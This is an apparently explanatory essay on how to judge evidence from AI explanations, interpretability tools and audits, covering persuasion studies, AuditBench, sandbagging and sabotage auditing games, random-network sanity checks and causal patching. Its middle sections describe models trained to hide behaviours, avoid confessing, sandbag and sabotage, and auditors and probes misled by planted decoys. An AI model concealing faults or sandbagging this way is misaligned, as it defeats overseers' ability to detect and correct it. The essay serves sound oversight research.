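Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used this design to compare explanations from language models. They took problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who knew some science but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

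Five groups of 25 people saw a model's answers. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the *reasoning trace*, the text the model wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth saw that other model's arguments for and against the answer.

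| What readers saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Many papers give only *precision* (the share of accepted answers that were right) and *recall* (the share of right answers that readers accepted). The rates can still be worked out. Recall is the acceptance rate for right answers, and if half of the answers are wrong, the acceptance rate for those is

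recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

Palod and colleagues report a precision of 53.3% and a recall of 60.9% for readers who saw no explanation. These readers therefore accepted 60.9% of the right answers and 60.9 × 46.7 / 53.3, or about 53%, of the wrong ones. By the same calculation, readers accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones with one-sided explanations, 76.0% and 55% with traces, and 67.7% and 47% with arguments on both sides. These figures differ by about a percentage point from the rates reported directly in the paper, for reasons not given there, but the pattern is the same.

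The abstract calls traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". This description fits one-sided explanations better than traces. Compared with no explanation, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, so even they helped more than they hurt. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Readers judged about the same share of answers correctly with traces (60.5%) as with arguments on both sides (60.4%).

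The paper's main measure, *false trust*, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in their results it was highest with no explanation (47.3%), followed by one-sided explanations (43.9%), traces (41.9%) and arguments on both sides (40.9%).

False trust is also a poor test for persuasion. If an explanation raised the first group's acceptance rates by 20 points each, to 80.4% and 74.2%, false trust would rise only from 47.3% to 48.0%. False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same readers would have a false trust of 9%, even if their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers didn't change.

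The result for arguments on both sides is still the most interesting one for overseers. Readers who saw these arguments accepted 110 of 192 answers, as many as readers who saw no explanation, but seven more of the accepted answers were right and seven fewer were wrong. Traces did as well on accuracy by getting people to accept more right answers, whereas arguments on both sides worked partly by getting them to reject wrong ones. An overseer who fears approving a bad model more than delaying a good one should prefer an explanation that helps people reject wrong answers.

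It isn't clear why the arguments worked. In the paper's example, the AI had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, but didn't identify an actual one. Perhaps readers took the lack of a specific objection as a sign that the answer was correct, but the study didn't test this.

Ranking the explanations by participants' ratings would have put a different type first. Participants said that one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces, even though another model had written the one-sided explanations without seeing how the first one worked. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8% of the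 time, compared with 66.7%).

### What 25 people per group can show

Every significance test in the paper compares the group that saw arguments on both sides with another group. None compares traces or one-sided explanations with no explanation, so no test supports the claim that they significantly increased false trust.

Two of the tests on readers' judgements did find a difference. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided explanation as with arguments on both sides (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). Readers with no explanation had 0.72 times the odds of judging an answer correctly (0.53 to 0.97). But in a simpler comparison in the same appendix, the second difference was 7.3 percentage points (−2.6 to 17.0), so there may be no real difference.

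The paper doesn't test whether any explanation widened the gap, but we can estimate this roughly from the acceptance rates, each of which rests on about 100 judgements. If we treat the judgements as independent, traces widened the gap by 15 ± 19 points, arguments on both sides by 15 ± 20, and one-sided explanations by 10 ± 19. Any of the three might only persuade, and the margins are too wide to rank them.

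A researcher would need about 320 judgements of each kind per group, or 80 people judging eight answers each, to detect a 15-point widening four times out of five. A 5-point widening would take more than 700 people per group. Few teams will run a study that large on human experts, which is one reason to use AI readers for a first test.

### An AI reader with interpretability tools

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on tools that read a model's internal activity. They first collected odd behaviours from the model Gemma-3-27B and edited the prompts to see what stopped them. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

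A second AI model, the predictor, then read the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Of these claims, 682 were true and 612 were false. In some runs, the predictor could also use a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle* (a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) or a *natural-language autoencoder* (which describes internal activity in sentences).

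None of the tools improved the predictions. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor, the AUROC was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 without tools to 0.746 with the sparse autoencoder and 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools did change the predictor's answers, though. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus accepted 63% of the true claims instead of 73%, and 19% of the false ones instead of 26%. This is persuasion again, but this time it made Opus more sceptical of true and false claims alike. Someone who tested the tool only on false claims would have concluded that it improved accuracy from 74% to 81%.

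In one example, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user never mentioned, because the name was the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's sentences were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. Given these sentences, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without them, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer. In general, the sentences mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

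Anyone with access to the model can answer these questions without a tool, by making the edit. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on them is a bad sign for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. That seems right, although a human expert might use the same tools better, and the study left out methods such as activation patching because they come close to running the experiment.

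### Auditors and planted faults

Overseers need to judge a whole model, so researchers can adapt the design by training hidden faults into some models and leaving others sound. They give both kinds to auditors who don't know which is which. Some auditors get interpretability tools and others don't, but all have the same time and other resources. The researchers then count the faults found and the false alarms. These counts show how often sound models pass and how often faulty ones do, which was missing from the clean report at the start.

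The largest experiment of this kind, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), measures whether tools inform an auditor but not whether they persuade it. It trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. With only ordinary chat, the guesses included the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model, by having a helper model write many openings of texts for the audited model to continue.

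The effect of interpretability tools depended on how the researchers trained the models. When a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, the tools raised auditors' success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When it had learned from example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, auditors did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

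Some individual results look much better. Sparse autoencoders helped the auditor detect a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16, but with the text-continuation tool it succeeded in 15. The worst tool, which altered internal activity to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often output descriptions of faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that interpretability tools helped an auditor who otherwise saw only inputs and outputs, but less than other techniques did.

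The *AuditBench* experiment can't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a fault and the auditor got ten guesses. False alarms were the main problem in a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with human auditors, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared two models that *sandbagged*, meaning that they hid their abilities in tests, and three that did not. Another team had to tell them apart. It spent 160 hours on transcripts, prompts and probes for deception, then another 80 after getting permission to train the models.

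In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game at Anthropic. A human researcher worked with an automated auditor to find the three models, out of five, that the company had trained to sabotage its work.

| Audit | Faulty models caught | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, before training the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
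| Taylor and colleagues, after training the models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

In the first round of the sandbagging game, the auditors concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was hiding its abilities on most of the tests. If those rates held generally, a pass should make an overseer more worried about a model.

The probes had pointed to deception in Cedar, and Taylor and colleagues think relying on them would have led to somewhat better verdicts. But the probes also reacted to a harmless habit of using double negatives, which the other team had planted to confuse them, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to use them. An accurate tool doesn't help an auditor who can't tell when to trust it, so the experiment has to score the auditor's verdicts as well as the tool's output.

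Anthropic's perfect score came from an easier test, because the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Even so, the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three. The human found the other two by reading the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored as most suspicious. The samples were also tiny. At 95% confidence, an audit that catches three faulty models out of three could still miss up to 63% of such models in the long run, and one that flags neither of two sound models could have a false alarm rate of up to 78%. Neither game compared auditors with and without interpretability tools, so neither can show what the tools added.

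Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How well interpretability tools detected a quirk still varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into a stage of the model's original training than when they added them afterwards, and the first approach is closer to how a real fault would arise. Quirks were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them from another model's outputs.

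Karvonen and colleagues suggest that quirks added by narrow training are easier to detect because they tend to show up in the internal activity as topics that appear nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for those. A naturally occurring behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. A detection rate from planted faults is therefore probably too optimistic for real ones, and researchers who report one should state how they planted the faults and whether the rate stayed as high under other training methods.

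## Comparing a result with an untrained network and with simpler methods

Planting faults in models takes too much effort to do for every interpretability result, but two easier checks work for almost any of them. The first is to run the same method on a network with random weights.

Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. The network can process text or images, but it has learned nothing. If a method explains this untrained network as well as the trained one, the explanation would probably have appeared whatever the trained network had learned. It therefore shouldn't change anyone's mind about the trained network, just as a clean report shouldn't if safe and unsafe models receive one equally often.

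### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to image classifiers. People had often judged saliency maps by eye. If a map highlighted the bird in a photograph, that seemed to show that the network had used that part of the image to recognise the bird.

The researchers compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained network of the same design. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could not learn what a bird looks like. A map that explains why a network classifies an image as a bird should change in both tests, but the maps from some methods hardly changed. The maps that changed least, from a method called Guided Backprop and its variants, closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using the network. An outline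 of a bird looks like a good explanation because a person would also look at the bird to identify it.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual evidence for a sparse autoencoder's features is that someone can describe what activates each one and use the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of evidence on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the normal models and on versions with random weights. Another AI model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge where the features were active.

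The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model tested overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest model scored noticeably worse than the trained one. A method that passes this check on a small model may therefore still fail it on a large one.

Many features of the random networks responded to a single word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "tasks". Such features are easy to describe, so they score well. The trained models had simple features too, but some of their features responded to a variety of words and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the average score did not show when they measured how many different words activated each feature. The variety increased in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random networks.

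Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Each feature has a direction, which is the pattern of internal activity it stands for. In their main baseline, the directions started random and training could turn them by at most 37 degrees. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. On a test of editing facts in the model, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the normal one.

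These numbers make the baseline seem more random than it was. The directions lie in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a turn of 37 degrees towards a useful direction leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The fully random directions did match normal ones on one test, which measured how well the best single feature could identify a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

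They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right features.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The analysis had tested many small volumes of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

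*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers often make similar mistakes. One of its examples uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random ones. Searching the model's internal activity on 300 sentences from film reviews, without correcting for multiple comparisons, still turned up parts of the network whose activity correlated with whether a review was positive.

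Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 features for a relationship to lying, and none of them has one. At the 1% significance level, an unrelated feature passes one time in a hundred, so about 100 features will pass. If the researcher publishes the best five with their most convincing examples, the result will look like a discovery. Even if 50 of the 10,000 features are related to lying and the test finds 40 of them, about 140 features will pass, and roughly 70% of those will be unrelated to lying.

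The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 10,000 features a threshold of 1% becomes one in a million. The researcher can also choose candidates on half of the data and retest only those on the other half, where about one of the 100 false hits would pass again. In either case, readers need to know how many features the researcher searched, and a report that shows only the features that passed omits this number.

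Random networks can also provide the correction. *The Dead Salmons* recommends running the whole analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones. If *k* of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of getting such a result by chance is estimated as

(1 + *k*) / (1 + *B*).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. That is just low enough for one test at the usual 5% level, but a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features would require about 200,000 random networks. Comparing the best score among all the features in the trained network with the best score in each random network takes much less computation. Each best score is chosen from the same number of features, so 20 random networks are enough.

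### What if the structure is in the data?

A correction for multiple tests removes chance findings, but some results from random networks are not due to chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from BERT's internal activity. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT.

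A random network can carry information about sentiment because its input does. A sentence containing "terrible" is probably from a bad review, and random layers scramble the word without erasing it, so a probe can learn to recognise what is left. This suggests an objection to the comparison with an untrained network. Unlike the salmon, which couldn't see the photographs, the random network receives the text, so an explanation that works on it may have found real structure in the data.

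In most of the random networks that Heap and colleagues tested, each word still had its own fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, even if the numbers were random. As a control, the researchers gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores for the descriptions fell to about chance. The descriptions had worked because the network received the same numbers each time a word appeared. Heap and colleagues also use small artificial examples to show that random layers can preserve this kind of structure in their input and may even sharpen it.

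So the objection is right that such findings needn't be mistakes. But a researcher who says that a network *learned* to represent sentiment is making a claim about training, and structure that existed before training doesn't support that claim. The evidence for it is how much the trained network outperforms the random one.

A trained network may do only slightly better than a random one. *The Dead Salmons* tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A probe that predicted latitude and longitude from the trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had added something, but comparing them only with guessing would have attributed to them everything the embeddings already contained.

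The right random network to compare against depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests whether training the later layers added anything beyond the embeddings. Researchers should report which network they used.

A result that fails the check can still be useful. If a probe detects angry customers equally well in a random network, a company can use it to sort complaints, although working directly from the words would probably be simpler. Failing also doesn't show that the trained network lacks a representation of anger, since a better method might find one. Several incompatible explanations can pass the check, so causal tests are needed to choose between them.

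### "Reasoning" features that respond to stock phrases

Results can also mislead when the difference between two sets of text is real but has another cause. Several research groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing a model's activity on worked solutions with its activity on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed the same procedure in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* and then tried to disprove the results.

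For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. The average difference in activity was between 0.7 and 1.0 standard deviations. With 1,000 texts of each kind, a difference of this size would remain statistically significant after correcting for tens of thousands of tests. But worked solutions contain more stock words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects those words would also show a significant difference.

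Ma and colleagues therefore took a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. That range includes weak effects, and the researchers counted the strongest result from six ways of inserting the words, which makes chance results more likely to be counted. In the 14 combinations reported in the main part of the paper, 74% of the features responded at least weakly and 44% responded strongly. The 44% figure is safer to quote, and it is still evidence against interpreting these features as reasoning.

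The researchers used another AI model to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, the model had up to ten rounds to write ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. For example, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine could activate a feature if it began in the chatty style of a model's written reasoning. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

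The test was very demanding, and none of the features was known in advance to be genuine, so we can't tell whether a real reasoning feature would have passed. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features. They suggest that sparse autoencoders are biased towards stock words because the same words recur in many solutions, while the reasoning varies. An autoencoder limited to a few features at a time can capture a stock word with one feature, but would need many to capture the reasoning.

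### Would a simpler method do as well?

The second check compares a method with the simplest one that could do the same job. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for sparse autoencoders on two tasks, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The second was *steering*, which means making the model bring the concept into its answers, for instance by changing its internal activity.

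Detection scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score combines the three ratings and is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
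| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept as its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The published autoencoder features did badly on both tasks. For detection, the features' labels caused most of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries contained suitable features. But counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the model, scored 0.914.

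Word counts may have done so well partly because an AI model wrote the texts that contained the concepts, and word counts can pick up on the words it tends to use. An overseer is more likely to need help detecting something that the wording doesn't reveal, such as a lie, and these results don't show which method would be best at that. Probes were worse than autoencoder features at steering.

Besides the disappointing results in *AxBench*, Korznikov and colleagues cite negative results on practical tasks that Smith and others at Google DeepMind published in 2025.

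### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that *AxBench* had underestimated sparse autoencoders. An AI model had written each feature's published label based on text that activated the feature. Wu and colleagues had themselves warned that such labels were often shallow and partly responsible for the poor scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen used human-written labels. These were the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on the Stack Exchange forums. Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag, removed those that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They developed the procedure on one layer of the larger Gemma model and then tried it on another. With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about as high on steering as LoRA did in *AxBench*.

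This is a real improvement, and it undermines the idea that autoencoder features are generally useless for steering. But the result isn't directly comparable with the LoRA score, which comes from the original *AxBench* concepts. The new concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. The 50 best matches are also weak evidence about a typical feature, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts from the published list.

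Jørgensen and Hansen partly answer the first point. On the rating for whether the concept appeared in the answer, their features scored nearly as well as prompts, which had not happened with the published labels. If the concepts had merely been easier, prompts and features should both have scored higher, and the gap between them would not necessarily have narrowed.

They also write that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each. But *AxBench* reports that Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept, so the choice of strength is unlikely to explain the improvement.

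The full title of the reply says that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines". They probably do outperform some, such as the difference between averages, but prompting, the simplest baseline, still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen call that comparison somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. The comparison is fair for a company that wants to control what its model writes. But steering is still useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a feature's label is right, even when a prompt would work better, because it shows whether changing the feature changes the output in the way the label predicts.

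## Testing whether a component does what the explanation says

An explanation can pass both of these checks and still be wrong about what a part of the network does. To test this, researchers have to change that part and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Some of these experiments support only weak claims, and it is easy to take their results as proof of stronger ones.

### Three grades of evidence

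The distinctions that Joshi and colleagues draw about refusal follow a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three grades:

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activity at a layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
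| Counterfactual | For this very prompt, a given change would have produced refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

Readers can easily confuse the overall effect of an intervention with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a model refuses 20 out of 100 jailbreak prompts, and refuses 60 after researchers change the activity at one layer. A company wants to know whether the change would have stopped one particular jailbreak that got through. If the model still refuses the original 20, the change stopped 40 of the 80 successful jailbreaks, or 50%. If it now answers all of the original 20, the change stopped 60 of the 80, or 75%. The totals therefore put the chance between 50% and 75%, but the company can't tell from them whether the change would have stopped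 that jailbreak.

In medicine, researchers usually couldn't take the question further, because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Researchers with access to a network can rerun the same prompt with the same random draws and make the change, if they can say exactly which numbers they would have changed. It is much harder to say whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers have to decide which activity would have been different and what would have stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that this requires a model of how the network's parts interact, which ordinary patching experiments don't provide.

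### Why a successful intervention may not single out one mechanism

Suppose researchers suspect that a part of the network, A, causes refusals. They can insert A's activity from a refused prompt into a prompt that the model normally answers, or remove A's activity from a refused prompt. The results depend on whether another part, B, is also involved:

| How the network produces refusal | After inserting A's activity | After removing A's activity |
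|---|---|---|
| A does it alone | The model refuses | The model answers |
| Either A or B is enough | The model refuses | The model still refuses |
| A and B are both needed | The model still answers | The model answers |

Researchers can't tell whether A has a substitute if they only insert A's activity, or whether A needs B if they only remove it. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both, though even this doesn't rule out every alternative.

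The same problem arises in neuroscience. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover in time for the movement. Each side could apparently restore the other, so an experiment on one side alone could have made that side look unimportant.

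Language models can also compensate when researchers disable some attention heads (the parts that move information between words). Later parts can make up for some of the loss, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect from disabling a head doesn't show that the head is unimportant. Large effects can mislead too. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops normal singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to it recover, because the sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits that depend on the region.

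Hu and colleagues also distinguish *causal relevance* from *causal role*. If inserting A's activity makes a model refuse, A is causally relevant to refusal, but its role is still unclear. It might detect harmful requests, make the model more cautious in general, or carry the information that the prompt mentions weapons. More patching of the same sort won't separate these possibilities, so a researcher who claims to know what A does should test cases where they differ. For example, when someone asks which museum has the best medieval swords, A should be active if it detects mentions of weapons, but not if it detects harmful requests.

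Sparse autoencoders do not even give a unique set of parts. Leask and others (2025), cited by Lin and Liu, found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Features from the larger autoencoder also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. A model's "refusal feature" may therefore depend on the size of the autoencoder the researchers trained.

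### Attention weights

An early dispute about such claims was over *attention weights*. Many language networks of the 2010s computed a list of numbers for each word and averaged the lists, giving some words more weight than others. The weights add up to 1, so they are easy to display as a heat map, and people often assumed the brightest words were the reason for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a network's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. In one example, a network gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The network's original weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace found different weights that highlighted "was" and also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights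 at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

They also ranked the words in each text by attention and by how strongly the output responded to small changes in each word. They measured the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. For networks that read the words in order, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset. On one large set of film reviews it was about 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. Agreement was higher for simpler networks that processed each word separately, at 0.48 to 0.84. A likely reason is that when a network reads in order, the numbers at "waste" also contain information about the surrounding words, so the attention on that position reflects more than the word itself.

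Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights but left the rest of the network unchanged, although training had adjusted them together. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed training complete networks to use different attention weights. They found that even alternative weights that reliably gave the same predictions did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the attention weights a network learns are not arbitrary.

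Both sides can be right, because learned weights may contain useful information about a text even if other weights would produce the same prediction. But the film review is a serious problem for anyone who presents a heat map as *the* reason for a decision, since "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason.

The argument then became less important. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended saliency methods for finding which words mattered most, because they were designed for that purpose (though some had failed the comparison with an untrained network). *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon". Researchers studying newer models have often turned to patching attention heads, which at least tests whether a head affects the answer.

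### Where a fact is traced and where an edit works

Meng and others (2022) wanted to find out where language models store facts. Their method, *causal tracing*, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, those layers would have recovered

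(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 50% of the loss.

On average, the largest effects came from early and middle *MLP layers*, which process the numbers for each word separately. Meng and others therefore built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to give the model a new "fact". The edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place.

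In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. At layer 6, where the ROME editing method is usually applied, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

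Those figures may make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never raised the share explained by more than 3.2 percentage points.

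The high scores weaken the original argument in any case, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at the traced layer is hardly evidence that the fact is stored there. Researchers need to compare a successful edit with the same edit made where the explanation predicts it will fail.

Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where the network carries information about the fact, but not where a change would best alter the answer. Tracing also drew attention to the last word of the subject ("Needle" in the example), where edits work better on average than at other words. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and models no larger than GPT-J, so much larger models might behave differently.

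### A patch that uses a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can succeed in the wrong place. Their subject was *subspace patching*, in which researchers replace only some of the information in a part's activity, often a single direction. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers that make up the activity. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, researchers take the activity from a second prompt, measure how far it extends along *v*, and make the first prompt's activity match:

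new activity = old activity + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*v*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the distances along *v* for the two prompts.

A hypothetical component's activity consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The number *a* is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but it doesn't affect anything later in the network. The number *b* is 0 for every request, but if it rose, the network would add twice its value to a refusal score. The network's real refusal mechanism is elsewhere and adds 1 to the score when a request is harmful.

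A harmful request gives this part the activity (1, 0), and a harmless one gives (0, 0). Now patch from the harmful request into the harmless one along the diagonal, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). The harmful activity extends 1/√2 along the diagonal and the harmless activity extends 0, so the new activity is

(0, 0) + (1/√2) × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (½, ½).

Since *b* is now ½, the refusal score rises by 1, exactly as if the request had been harmful. Patching *a* alone, *b* alone or the whole part leaves the score unchanged:

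| What the researchers patch | Activity after the patch | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *b* alone | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole part | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal | (½, ½) | +1 |

The diagonal patch works because *a* differs between the prompts and *b* affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call *a* a *disconnected* direction and *b* a *dormant* one. Someone who saw only the successful patch would conclude that the network represents harmfulness along the diagonal and uses it to refuse, even though *b* never changes in normal use.

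Real networks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768 before any other part can use them. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the output.

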